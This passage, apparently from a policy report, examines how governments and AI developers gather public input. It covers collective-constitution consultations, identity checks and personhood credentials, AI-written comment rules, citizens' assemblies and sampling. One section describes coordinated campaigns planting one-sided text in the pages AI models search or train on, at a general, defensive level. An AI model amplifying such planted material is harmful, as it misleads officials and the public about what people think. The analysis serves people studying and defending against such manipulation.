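A company can also ask people directly how a model should behave. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned the answers into a *constitution*, a list of principles used to train a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave.

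Both companies recruited participants instead of opening a form to everyone, which prevented a flood of responses but didn't eliminate selection bias. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race. They excluded anyone who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. People who don't follow AI therefore had no say, even though it may affect them too. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, and required every participant to read English.

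Participants in the two consultations gave different kinds of feedback. Anthropic's participants voted on general statements in Polis and could add their own after casting 30 votes. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. OpenAI's participants each read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without commenting on the Model Spec.

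People agree more easily on general statements, and the median statement in the Anthropic exercise scored 0.70 out of 1 on Polis's measure of agreement across groups. But general statements don't settle hard cases. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, about later work with communities that wrote their own constitutions, makes this point about "be fair" and "be respectful". Those communities enjoyed writing the rules but made little use of the resulting chatbots. Asking people about specific hard cases shows what they want in those cases, but someone then has to infer a general rule from their answers.

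Huang and colleagues cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because a model can't do that. They then took the statements with the most agreement across groups until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723. Since Polis had found two groups, a statement needed roughly 85% agreement in both, or more in one to make up for less in the other. A longer company constitution would have lowered the cut-off, so the length of a document that had nothing to do with the participants determined how many of their ideas were included.

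They also merged statements that made the same point, so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight in training. This helps guard against campaigns, which can move a point up a ranking like Consult's by repeating it. Here, extra versions of a principle would have added no weight, although extra votes for it could have.

OpenAI used a reasoning model to rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The figure measures agreement on rankings, not approval of the Model Spec's contents, and if it counts pairs of answers, guessing would give 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement could come from that training rather than the document. Researchers and another model then looked at the disagreements and proposed changes. One researcher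 saw that participants would want a model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a preference the automated process had missed. But OpenAI expects human review to become impractical as it consults more people, so it would face the same choice as an agency that receives too many letters.

### What changed, and who decided

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which came from the public. About half the ideas in the two overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other on language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

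The experiment shows that public input can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model did what the participants wanted. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether it followed the principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. After any change in the rules, a model's behaviour can differ from what was intended. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training may lag behind the Spec, or teach behaviour that doesn't carry over to new situations as intended.

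OpenAI's consultation changed the rules for its models at least slightly. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for "an unspecified or broad audience". Many participants supported wider permission for political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It also postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

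The objection to tailored political content is reasonable. A participant who sees one tailored message can't judge what a million of them would do, and such messages would make the campaigns described earlier easier to run. But a company could dismiss almost any result it disliked by arguing that participants had overlooked something, since they always will have. OpenAI could have explained the risk and asked participants again, but it says it didn't check its final proposals with them.

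Both companies kept control of the outcome. Anthropic's researchers and their partners chose the opening statements, the moderation rules and the cut-off. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, but staff from several departments approve the final version, and public feedback is only one of the things they consider. This protects the rules from a campaign that captures a consultation, but participants also can't overrule the company when it is wrong.

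### Turning preferences into criteria

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which used the same participants but looked at their reasons. For each prompt, people rated criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid from −10 to 10, and could add their own. After models filtered out unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts. The researchers released the full list and a shorter one with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

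The shorter list is easier to use, but it hides disagreement. The full list on the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, includes one request to leave out religious commentary and another to explain the Islamic context. The shorter list includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues say that the shorter list often reflects the biases of the dominant views among their participants.

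The full list has the opposite problem, because one person can have too much influence. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 4, it counts for 4 × 2 = 8. Only the person who wrote an extra criterion rated it, so if she gave it 10, it counts for 10 × 1 = 10. She may sincerely care that much, but a strategic rater would give 10 to every criterion she wrote.

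Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's overall ranking on about 75% of comparisons, so they predict a group's preferences roughly and an individual's poorly. The researchers present the scores as a way to measure and debate models' behaviour. This is safer than training models on them directly, because people can read a bad criterion and object to it.

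### Public text that models learn from or look up

People can influence a model without rating it or joining a consultation, because it may learn from what they publish. In *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, Scala (2026) warns that a coordinated campaign can contaminate the sources that AI systems search and summarise. The model may then give a plausible summary of a distorted set of documents. Scala argues that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

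The effect depends on how the model uses the text. If a model looks up documents when it answers a question, a campaign can affect the answer as soon as its pages appear in the search results. Suppose an official asks for the main arguments about a little-known rule, and the model reads the top ten pages. A campaign that wrote six of them would supply most of the material, even if its pages were a tiny fraction of the internet. Wu and Saxena's result suggests that the pages would only have to be one-sided, not false. The official can at least check which pages the model used and exclude the bad ones.

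If text from a public feedback campaign enters a model's training data, it may influence answers long after the campaign is over, and the model may be unable to identify where an argument came from. Deleting the original page won't remove what the model has already learned. Even a campaign that supplies a tiny share of the training text may have a large influence on answers about a narrow subject, because it may account for much of the writing on that subject.

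Public consultation records could distort the AI models trained on them. The public record of the FCC's net neutrality proceeding contains millions of fake comments, and a developer that collected it without removing them would train a model on invented opinions. A swarm of AI personas could plant similar material in local forums. If a later model treats this material as evidence of what people think and helps write the next round of comments, real people could send the same arguments back to the agency without knowing where they came from.

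Developers can filter suspicious text, but they face the same difficulty as an agency looking for fake letters. Scala points out that genuine movements also produce similar messages at similar times. A filter that removed every post that looked coordinated might keep out a company's fake supporters, but it could also remove a tenants' campaign, leaving later models with less information about what those tenants wanted.

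## Identity checks, limits and filters at the point of entry

An agency can try to stop false or excessive submissions before a person or model reads them. It can ask senders to prove something about themselves, limit what each one sends, or screen the text. Most of these measures work against one kind of failure and do little about the others, so an agency that picks the wrong one may lose letters from real people for almost no benefit.

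### Confirming an email address

The lightest check is for the agency to email a link to the address on a letter and count the letter only if someone clicks the link. This protects people whose details a campaign has taken from a marketing list, because the link goes to them rather than the campaign. It also gives better evidence than asking later. When the South Coast air agency wrote to 172 people named on emails it had already received, 167 never answered, and their silence didn't show whether they had sent the emails. If they had failed to click a link on the day the emails arrived, that would at least have been a reason for doubt.

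Email confirmation doesn't stop letters from invented people, because whoever invents a person can also open an email account in that name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that email addresses and phone numbers aren't scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to two people. The check also excludes some genuine letters. If 5% of 10,000 genuine senders miss the confirmation link because it goes to spam, the consultation loses 500 letters.

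Many forms add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended such a check for agencies that run their own comment sites in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). AI systems can now solve these puzzles, and Adler and colleagues already considered them inadequate in 2024. A cap on submissions from one internet connection would probably have worked better than a CAPTCHA against the UK's vaping bots. But everyone in a library may share a connection, so a burst of submissions from one connection should lead to a further check rather than an automatic refusal.

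### Logging in with a legal identity

Requiring a government login ties each letter to a person whose identity the state has verified. This prevents people from writing under a made-up identity or, unless they steal an account, under someone else's name. It also lets the agency reject a second letter from the same person. But officials can find out who criticised them. Adler and colleagues note that Estonia's national ID card lets people sign contracts online but isn't designed to hide which cardholder signed.

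Not every country has a suitable login. The European Union is building a digital identity wallet, but according to *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) it isn't fully deployed yet and depends on identities issued by recognised authorities. Where no such system exists, an agency might ask for a photo of the sender holding a driving licence. That is a poor substitute, because AI tools can fake the photo and criminals can buy pictures of real people holding their passports. The agency would also have to store thousands of sensitive documents, even for a consultation on something as minor as a bus lane.

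### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is meant to give the agency the one fact it needs, that a real person has written only once, without telling it who she is. Adler and colleagues set two requirements. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can link her activity across different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. They leave the technical design open, but a common approach goes like this:

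1. Jane shows an issuer, such as a tax office, that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. She might do this with a document, a visit or a biometric scan.
2. Her phone picks a secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it. The issuer knows that Jane has a credential but can't recognise it later.
3. When Jane comments, her phone combines the secret with a number for that consultation to produce a pseudonym. She always gets the same pseudonym for the same consultation and a different one for any other.
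4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that convinces the agency of a fact without revealing the secret behind it. Here the fact is that an issuer signed the secret and that the pseudonym comes from it.
5. The agency checks the proof and searches its list for the pseudonym. If it finds a match, Jane has already commented.

A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. The bus lane consultation has the number 5, a consultation on parks has the number 7, and Jane's secret is 6. Her bus lane pseudonym is the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. Her parks pseudonym is the remainder of 7⁶, which is 4. If she comments on the bus lane again, her pseudonym is still 8.

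To prove that she knows the secret behind the 8, her phone picks a random number, say 3, and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The agency replies with a random challenge, say 2. The phone answers 3 + 2 × 6 = 15. The agency checks that 5¹⁵ leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8², and both leave 19. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge, but not to whichever one the agency chose. The agency can't work out the 6 from the 15 because it doesn't know the 3. With numbers this small it could find both by trial and error, so real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a fast enough way to do this. The phone proves in a similar but longer way that the issuer signed the secret.

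### Where credentials fail

People who pass an identity check can still lend someone their phone or take money to approve a letter. World ID, which is already in use, ties each credential to one person through a biometric check, but *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that such guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials and software can't generate them. As calculated earlier, it would have taken about 16,500 opposing responses to cancel out the majority in the UK vaping consultation. If each borrowed credential cost £5, the total would be £82,500, far more than the cost of a script but a small fraction of the $4 million that marketing firms earned in the net neutrality case.

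Adler and colleagues propose that credentials expire or that holders regularly authenticate again. This limits theft and permanent sale. It does less to prevent lending, because a holder can pass the check and then approve another paid letter. Privacy also makes lending harder to investigate, since the agency sees only unconnected pseudonyms and can't ask their owners who paid them.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as a person. The computer scientist John Douceur showed that a system without a central authority can't, in general, prevent one participant from appearing as many, and *Identity Amortization* (2026) starts from this result. But a central authority that issues credentials can refuse them to people it dislikes or create them for people who don't exist. If a government gave itself 10,000 extra credentials, its letters would look like everyone else's, because the agency can't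 trace any credential to a name. Publishing the number of credentials in each district would expose a large fraud of this kind but not a small one.

Issuers also need a way to cancel lost and stolen credentials. *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework* (2025) lists among its goals letting a service check that a credential is still valid without learning whose it is. That would protect the holder's privacy, but an issuer could still silence a holder by cancelling their credential.

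Adler and colleagues favour several competing issuers, partly to limit this power. But they limit each person to one credential per issuer, so if an agency accepts five issuers, one person can comment five times. In the example of a small consultation with 129 genuine comments, 26 fake opponents produced a tie. Six people with five credentials each could submit enough comments to do the same.

Some people can't get a credential because they have no documents, no phone or no fixed address. If their views differ from other people's, the identity check causes selection bias. For example, 1,000 people might want to comment on a plan for a homeless shelter. If the 800 with credentials are evenly split and 160 of the 200 without them support the plan, 56% of comments would be supportive with an open form, but only 50% with the check. An issuer could reduce this bias by accepting other evidence,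 such as a social worker's word, though each extra route also gives cheats another way to get a credential.

None of this has had a large test in a consultation, and according to *TwoStepDemocracy*, no such system is yet in use on a large scale. The evidence for credentials is therefore mostly that the cryptography is sound, although other parts of these systems are weaker.

### One submission per person

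A rule of one submission per person stops multiplication, provided the agency can enforce it. One activist can no longer be 500 residents.

An identity check doesn't make the people who send letters more representative of the public. In the hypothetical town where the 30% who opposed a plan sent 81% of the letters, each of the 3,700 letters came from a different person. A perfect identity check would have removed none of them, and 81% of the letters reaching the council would still have opposed the plan.

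The rule doesn't stop paid participation either. With 3,000 letters against the plan and 700 in favour, a developer could produce a tie for £46,000 by paying 2,300 other residents £20 each to write in support. Every one of those letters would comply with the rule. The rule also wouldn't have affected the 22,500 responses from Philip Morris's tool if each came from a different customer. A limit on submissions makes influence more expensive because the buyer has to find real people, but it can't establish whether they would have written without the money. An agency could ask senders to declare any payment, though the people it most wants to catch have the least reason to answer truthfully.

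A strict limit of one submission per person also loses information. An engineer who reports an error in the first week may notice another in the third week. The agency should let her add to or replace her submission, while still counting her as one person.

### Length limits and fees

A length limit only deals with overload from long letters. The example office could clear 1,000 ordinary messages a week, but only about 820 when 2 in 100 took twelve times as long as the rest. If a limit cut that to three times as long, the office could clear about 960, enough for the 900 that arrived. But a limit that keeps out 4,000 pages from a chatbot could also exclude the engineer's 40 pages of calculations. An agency can require a short statement of each point and accept evidence in an annex, which officials open when a point needs checking. People can get round a length limit by splitting one letter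 into ten, so it works best alongside a limit on the number of submissions.

Fees deter poorer people much more than richer ones. With the exponential distribution used earlier, a fee of £1 leaves e^(−1/5), or 82%, of the letters from a group for whom *pB* averages £5. If a poorer group cares just as much but can afford only half as much, its average is £2.50 and the fee leaves e^(−1/2.5), or 67%. A company, however, could send 16,500 letters for £16,500. Adler and colleagues likewise object that paid accounts on websites burden mainly people with low incomes and don't deter the most profitable abuse. A fee might be tolerable for repeated requests that benefit only the sender, but it is a bad filter for a process meant to find out what the public thinks.

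### Grouping near-duplicates

Grouping copies of a template saves reading time without turning anyone away. ACUS recommended that the government provide a common tool for this, and that agencies invite organisers to send one comment with many signatures instead of thousands of copies. An agency could then post a single example online, as long as it included the copies in its published total and let people confirm that theirs had arrived.

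Grouping similar comments can't show whether many people or one program sent them, and it may miss copies that a chatbot has reworded. These limits matter little if officials use the groups only to organise their reading, but become a problem if officials treat a large group as a sign of dishonesty.

### When a detector flags 13,500 letters

Suppose 10% of 100,000 messages are fabricated, and a detector catches 90% of the fabricated ones but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would miss 1,000 fabricated messages and flag 4,500 genuine ones.

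| | Fabricated | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 85,500 | 86,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

If the agency removes every letter the detector flags, a third of those removed will be genuine, because genuine letters outnumber fabricated ones nine to one and even a small error rate catches many of them. That share rises when fabrication is rarer. If only 1% of the letters were fabricated, the detector would flag 900 fabricated letters and 4,950 genuine ones, so 85% of those removed would be genuine. An agency that runs the same detector on every consultation will therefore remove mostly genuine letters from consultations with little or no fabrication.

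Removal still makes the headcount more accurate in this example, because the fabricated share falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the agency mainly wants information, removal does more harm than good, because the engineer's letter has a 1 in 20 chance of being discarded, while fake letters that repeat a point have little effect on a list of points.

The example is also optimistic because it assumes a detector that identifies fabricated submissions. Products on the market generally test for machine-written text, which doesn't prove that the sender is fake, so they also flag honest letters written with a chatbot. Many of these letters could come from people who need the help, such as those writing in a second language or with a disability.

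Watermarks, hidden signals that developers put in their models' output, don't solve this. Adler and colleagues note that people can alter the output to evade detection, and that users of some openly available models can delete the watermarking code. Watermarks will therefore mostly remain in text from people who have no reason to hide that they used AI.

Checking flagged letters with their senders is more useful than deleting them. The agency could email the 13,500 senders and keep every letter that someone confirms. If 80% of the genuine senders replied, it would lose 900 real letters instead of 4,500. An operator who controls the email accounts behind fake letters would confirm those too, so this check mainly protects against letters sent in other people's names.

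### What four sets of rules require

Three US documents and one from the UK deal with these problems. ACUS's recommendations apply to federal rulemaking, and so would H.R. 9643, a bill before the US House of Representatives. SB 1159 is a new California law. The ICO, the UK's information regulator, has published guidance on requests for information.

| | Status in early October 2026 | Text written with AI | Proof from the sender |
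|---|---|---|---|
| ACUS recommendations | Advice since June 2021 | Flag it or store it separately | A check for a human, not a name |
| H.R. 9643 | Through committee, not law | Each agency must adopt a policy | A check for a human |
| SB 1159 | Signed on 30 September 2026 | Allowed at an ordinary volume | No requirement |
| ICO guidance | In use since May 2026 | Valid like any other request | A real name |

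ACUS deliberately took no position on how much weight agencies should give to the number of comments. Its most practical recommendation was that agencies let people have comments falsely submitted in their names removed or made anonymous, even after the deadline, and record any removal. This would have helped some of the people whose names were used in the net neutrality record, provided they found out.

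H.R. 9643 would make part of this advice mandatory. Agencies would have to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment, and label mass comments. A person who submits 500 comments under 500 names would meet the first requirement. The timetable is also odd, because agencies would have one year to adopt a policy on computer-generated comments, while the Government Accountability Office would have two years to advise Congress on how to identify them.

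As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) would have let agencies post one copy of a mass comment with the number of submissions. The committee chairman's replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), omits that option. Both texts call mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process" and don't change how agencies consider them. The committee approved an amended bill, apparently the chairman's version, by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour, according to Legis1. Clay Higgins, the sponsor, said that "no one should oppose this bill" and that he had changed it to meet the minority's concerns, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026).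 The full House doesn't appear to have voted on it.

California's law faced no such opposition, passing the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, and the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) doesn't indicate a different date. Under the law, an AI system is not a "person" who can request records or comment. A natural person may still use AI to take part if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law sets no numerical limit. It also bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a natural person took part.

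That ban is narrower than the problem that prompted it. Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, cited the gas heater emails as at least 20,000 AI-generated comments, but CiviClick denies that AI wrote them. If the company is right, the ban wouldn't apply, even to emails sent in the names of people who never agreed. The customers who used Philip Morris's tool would also have complied with the law, since each was a real person who sent an ordinary number of responses.

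SB 1159 lets agencies check for AI using certain tools that come from an earlier state law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes these tools as detecting whether a company's own system made or altered audio, images or video. They could expose a fake speaker on a video call, but they may not help with letters and other written comments, since the description doesn't cover text.

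In Britain, ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), published on 6 May, focuses on the request rather than the technology and states that it doesn't change the law. The law firm Clarke Willmott points out that a request needs a real name to be valid, so an invented person has no right to an answer. If a request would cost too much to meet, the authority must help the sender narrow it. The ICO supplies wording that authorities can put on their websites, asking people to check that a chatbot-written request doesn't cover more than they want. In July, mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) reported separate guidance for people who use AI to make requests.

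The ICO lets authorities consider refusing a high volume of related AI-written information requests that a group sends as part of a campaign. H.R. 9643 would protect a similar campaign of comments on a US rule. The difference makes sense because each valid information request needs its own answer and a comment doesn't, so a government shouldn't copy the rules for one to the other.

### Anonymity, access and the right to petition

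The best argument for verification is that false letters harm people. Someone whose name is put to an opinion she doesn't hold loses control over what is said in her name, and honest writers lose influence when invented ones outnumber them. Cities and counties across California supported SB 1159 for reasons like these.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill, arguing that it put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. They were responding to an earlier version, before lawmakers added the right to use AI for one's own participation and the ban on impersonation. Both additions address part of the objection, but the vague limit on volume does not, because a tenant who uses a chatbot to file twenty requests about her building can't know in advance whether that number counts as ordinary.

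Groups that organise the public worry that anti-fraud measures will discourage everyone from taking part. In 2021 a coalition that included Free Press, which campaigns on media policy, urged ACUS not to treat comments from the public like fraudulent ones, and said that easy access matters most for Black, Latino and Indigenous communities. ACUS said in its final recommendations that widespread participation isn't itself a problem. The Center for Progressive Reform sees the waves of comments as evidence of "the public's hunger to participate in government", but accepts that they are hard to manage.

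In the US, the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). But the Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution doesn't oblige policymakers to listen or respond. An agency therefore probably has more freedom to decide which comments it counts than who may send one, so asking for proof before counting someone as a supporter is easier to defend than refusing her letter.

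How much proof of identity officials can reasonably ask for depends on what the comment is for. If an engineer shows that a calculation is wrong, officials can check it themselves, and her name adds nothing. If a writer reports what she saw inside a factory, her identity matters more, and ACUS notes that a false name reduces the value of such a comment. Yet she may also have the most to lose by giving her name. A personhood credential would let her comment without it, but her employer could still identify her from the details if, for example, only three people work the night shift she describes.

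## Sampling, separate channels and audits

An identity check can confirm that 3,700 letters came from 3,700 people, but it can't show what everyone else thinks. To find out, a government has to choose whom to ask instead of relying on whoever writes in. It can choose participants by lot, which is called random selection or sortition, so that they resemble the population.

### How a civic lottery works

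If a city picks people to consult by drawing 1,000 names at random from a full list of its addresses, a campaign's supporters have the same chance of selection whether they have sent 50,000 emails or none.

In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people spend several days studying an issue and then recommend a policy. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) describes how the members are usually selected. Organisers post thousands of invitations, and the people who accept form a pool. Software draws the panel from the pool at random, within quotas that set a minimum and maximum number for each group. Statisticians call this stratification. A panel of 100 for Wisconsin might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, with 30 to 36 of the 100 having a college degree.

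Fort Collins, Colorado, used a lottery in 2025 to get advice on the site of its former Hughes stadium. The City of Fort Collins' *Residents Invited to Shape the Future of the Hughes Site* describes invitations to 15,000 randomly chosen households, each with its own code. The codes make it hard to flood the applicant pool with invented residents, who would have no code to apply with. The city then drew 20 delegates to reflect its population by age, council district, housing status, income and education.

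A lottery that anyone can enter gives less protection. According to Cascade Business News' *Central Oregon Civic Action Project Accepting Applications for AI-Focused Civic Assembly*, organisers in Central Oregon took applications from across the region for an assembly on AI in December 2026 and planned to draw 30 members by lot. If 100 people applied to such a lottery out of curiosity and a campaign persuaded 300 supporters to apply, a simple draw would give the campaign 22 or 23 of the 30 seats on average.

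### Why 1,000 people can be enough

For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* support a proposal, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 1,000, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.0158, or 3.1 percentage points. In 95 of 100 such samples, the result would fall within 3.1 points of the true figure. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 1,000 people works as well for a country of 50 million as for a city of 1 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

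With 20 people the margin of error is 22 percentage points, so the Fort Collins delegates couldn't have measured how many residents held each view. Without a quota, a group that makes up 5% of the city would have a 36% chance of getting no seat. An assembly is useful for working through a problem and writing recommendations, but a government that wants to know how many people hold a view needs a larger sample.

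### When people turn down the invitation

The 3-point margin assumes that everyone selected takes part, and most people don't. Suppose 30% of a city's residents oppose a plan, and the city sends out 20,000 invitations. If 8% of opponents and 4% of supporters accept, the city hears from 480 opponents and 560 supporters. Opposition appears to be 46%, an error of 16 points that the margin doesn't include. Meng's formula applies to people who decline an invitation just as it does to people who never write a letter.

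Inviting people probably still narrows the gap in participation between the keen and the indifferent, because invitations reach many people who would never have written in, and organisers can pay those who take part. Snohomish County, Washington, paid $500 to each member of its 2026 assembly on the county's use of AI.

Quotas correct an imbalance only in the characteristics they cover. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, treated 1,151 UK survey respondents as a pool and drew panels from it by computer. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's views on climate change no better than panels with no quotas, and adding a quota for party affiliation barely helped. Quotas for climate concern substantially reduced the gap between the panels' views and the pool's.

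Organisers could add a quota for opinion on the subject, but they would need to know how opinion divides in the population. A census provides that information for age but not for opinion on a bus lane, and some people would also refuse to answer a survey on it. For a broad attitude such as concern about climate change, a good existing survey may be close enough.

Kalayci and colleagues also asked people which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. It mattered most that the member shared their party. In a climate assembly, a shared level of concern came next, ahead of every demographic characteristic. The characteristics Fort Collins used did not include politics or opinions about the site, so a resident could have found the panel demographically balanced and still felt unrepresented.

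People who accept may also drop out later. Across 3 US and 22 Canadian assemblies, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout rates among young people, indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with insecure housing or little education. Their method uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulates many possible sets of dropouts, and picks the standby members who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real data, it kept panels more balanced than common methods, with fewer standbys. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes choosing a panel that stays balanced without standbys.

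The Snohomish assembly may have shrunk in this way. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) reported a plan for about 40 members. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 took part, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) puts the number at 29.

### Real people with an automated moderator

Deliberative polls try to combine a survey with an assembly. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question opposing experts, then survey them again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if it had time to consider the issue.

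Traditionally, every small group needs a trained moderator, which limits the size of the event. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe a Stanford video platform that runs groups without one. It puts 8 to 15 people in each room and shows a queue of speakers, who may talk for up to 45 seconds each, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026). The software privately encourages quiet members to speak and suggests neglected arguments from a list approved by the organisers. It also flags abusive language, and people supervise the event. Much of this is ordinary software, though the platform uses language analysis to track which arguments have come up.

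More than 30,000 people used the Stanford platform up to the end of 2025. In March 2024, 468 people in Taiwan used it to discuss AI regulation. The best test was a randomised trial in Finland, in which people discussed drug policy and motoring taxes. Organisers assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, on video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. That suggests that automated moderation does little harm, although a trial of modest size could miss a small difference, and the platform's developers wrote the summary of the trial.

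In early tests, participants preferred a visible queue to a hidden system that shared speaking time slightly more equally. People may care about seeing how a process works as well as whether its result is fair.

The London borough of Camden has tried alternating between consulting a large group and a small one. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that ran the trial, describes four phases. First, more than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they needed care. A panel of 41, chosen at random to reflect the borough, then discussed the answers in three online sessions. Next, the wider public commented on the panel's ideas. Finally, the panel was to draw its conclusions from the comments.

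The panel's feedback was overwhelmingly positive, though several members disliked the audio-only discussions. This is weak evidence of quality, since it comes from the organiser and from people who had agreed to take part. The 41 members also seem to have come from the residents who answered the first question, so any imbalance in that group could have carried over to the panel.

### One proposal, 50,000 hostile messages

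A government can protect its decisions from being swayed by the volume of submissions if it collects evidence and preferences through separate channels. Anyone can submit facts and arguments through the open channel, where each argument counts once no matter how many people send it. The other channel measures preferences, using only people drawn at random.

Suppose a city with 1 million adults plans to charge £5 for driving into the centre on weekdays. It receives 50,000 messages against the charge and 2,000 in favour.

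In the open channel, software finds that 46,000 of the hostile messages are versions of one campaign's letter. A model labels every message separately, and officials check the results and merge them into 60 distinct points. They judge that 14 of these would change the plan if accepted, and each of the 14 gets one entry. One is the campaign's best argument, that night-shift workers have no bus home. Another comes from a single hospital porter, who noticed that the boundary puts the hospital's only car park inside the zone.

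The city then posts 20,000 invitations to random addresses and gets 1,000 replies. Before answering, respondents read a short briefing on the main points from the open channel, including those about the night-shift workers and the car park. Of the respondents, 55% are in favour, 38% are against and 7% are unsure. They also say how much they would each gain or lose, because a simple majority can hide a large loss to a few people.

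| | Open channel | Sampled channel |
|---|---|---|
| What arrives | 52,000 messages, 96% of them hostile | 1,000 replies to 20,000 invitations |
| What the mayor receives | 14 points that could change the plan, each with a full letter | 55% for, 38% against, 7% unsure |
| Note on reliability | 46,000 messages came from one campaign | Margin of 3 points, but only 5% replied |
| Effect of 50,000 more copies | None on the list of points | None on the percentages |

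The survey can also help estimate how many residents sent the hostile messages. If 50,000 different adult residents had sent them, they would make up 5% of the city, and about 50 of the 1,000 respondents should remember writing. If only three do, the best estimate is 3,000 local senders, and the number is probably below 9,000 even after allowing for sampling error. The other messages would have come from outsiders, repeat senders or invented people. Some respondents will have forgotten a message that took two clicks to send, but people who write letters are also more likely than others to answer a survey, so the errors partly offset each other.

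The mayor might move the boundary, add a night bus and go ahead with the charge, or she might drop it, because neither channel's results bind her. But she can no longer treat the 96% as public opinion, or ignore the porter because he was the only one to raise his point.

The design still requires someone to read the arguments. A campaign that can't gain by repeating one argument could ask a chatbot for 500 different ones, and someone would have to judge each. The campaign can also advertise to the whole city in the hope of reaching people in the sample, but that is ordinary persuasion and costs far more than sending copies to one inbox.

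RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* argues for making better use of the open channel. The advocacy group's example is a go-kart track in Sydney. When the track's lease came under threat, its supporters used AI to help them send the council 3,682 submissions. The previous record for a development application was 800. RadicalxChange favours software that looks for agreement across groups, as Polis does, so that 10,000 letters with one message count as one view. It relies on checks of where messages come from to catch anyone who fakes this agreement by inventing people whose other opinions differ. Even if the checks work, the method can't show how common a view is in the city, because it covers only people who wrote.

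### Auditing the model's reading

The open channel depends on a model finding the porter's point among 52,000 messages. An agency can check this with several tests, each of which catches a different kind of error.

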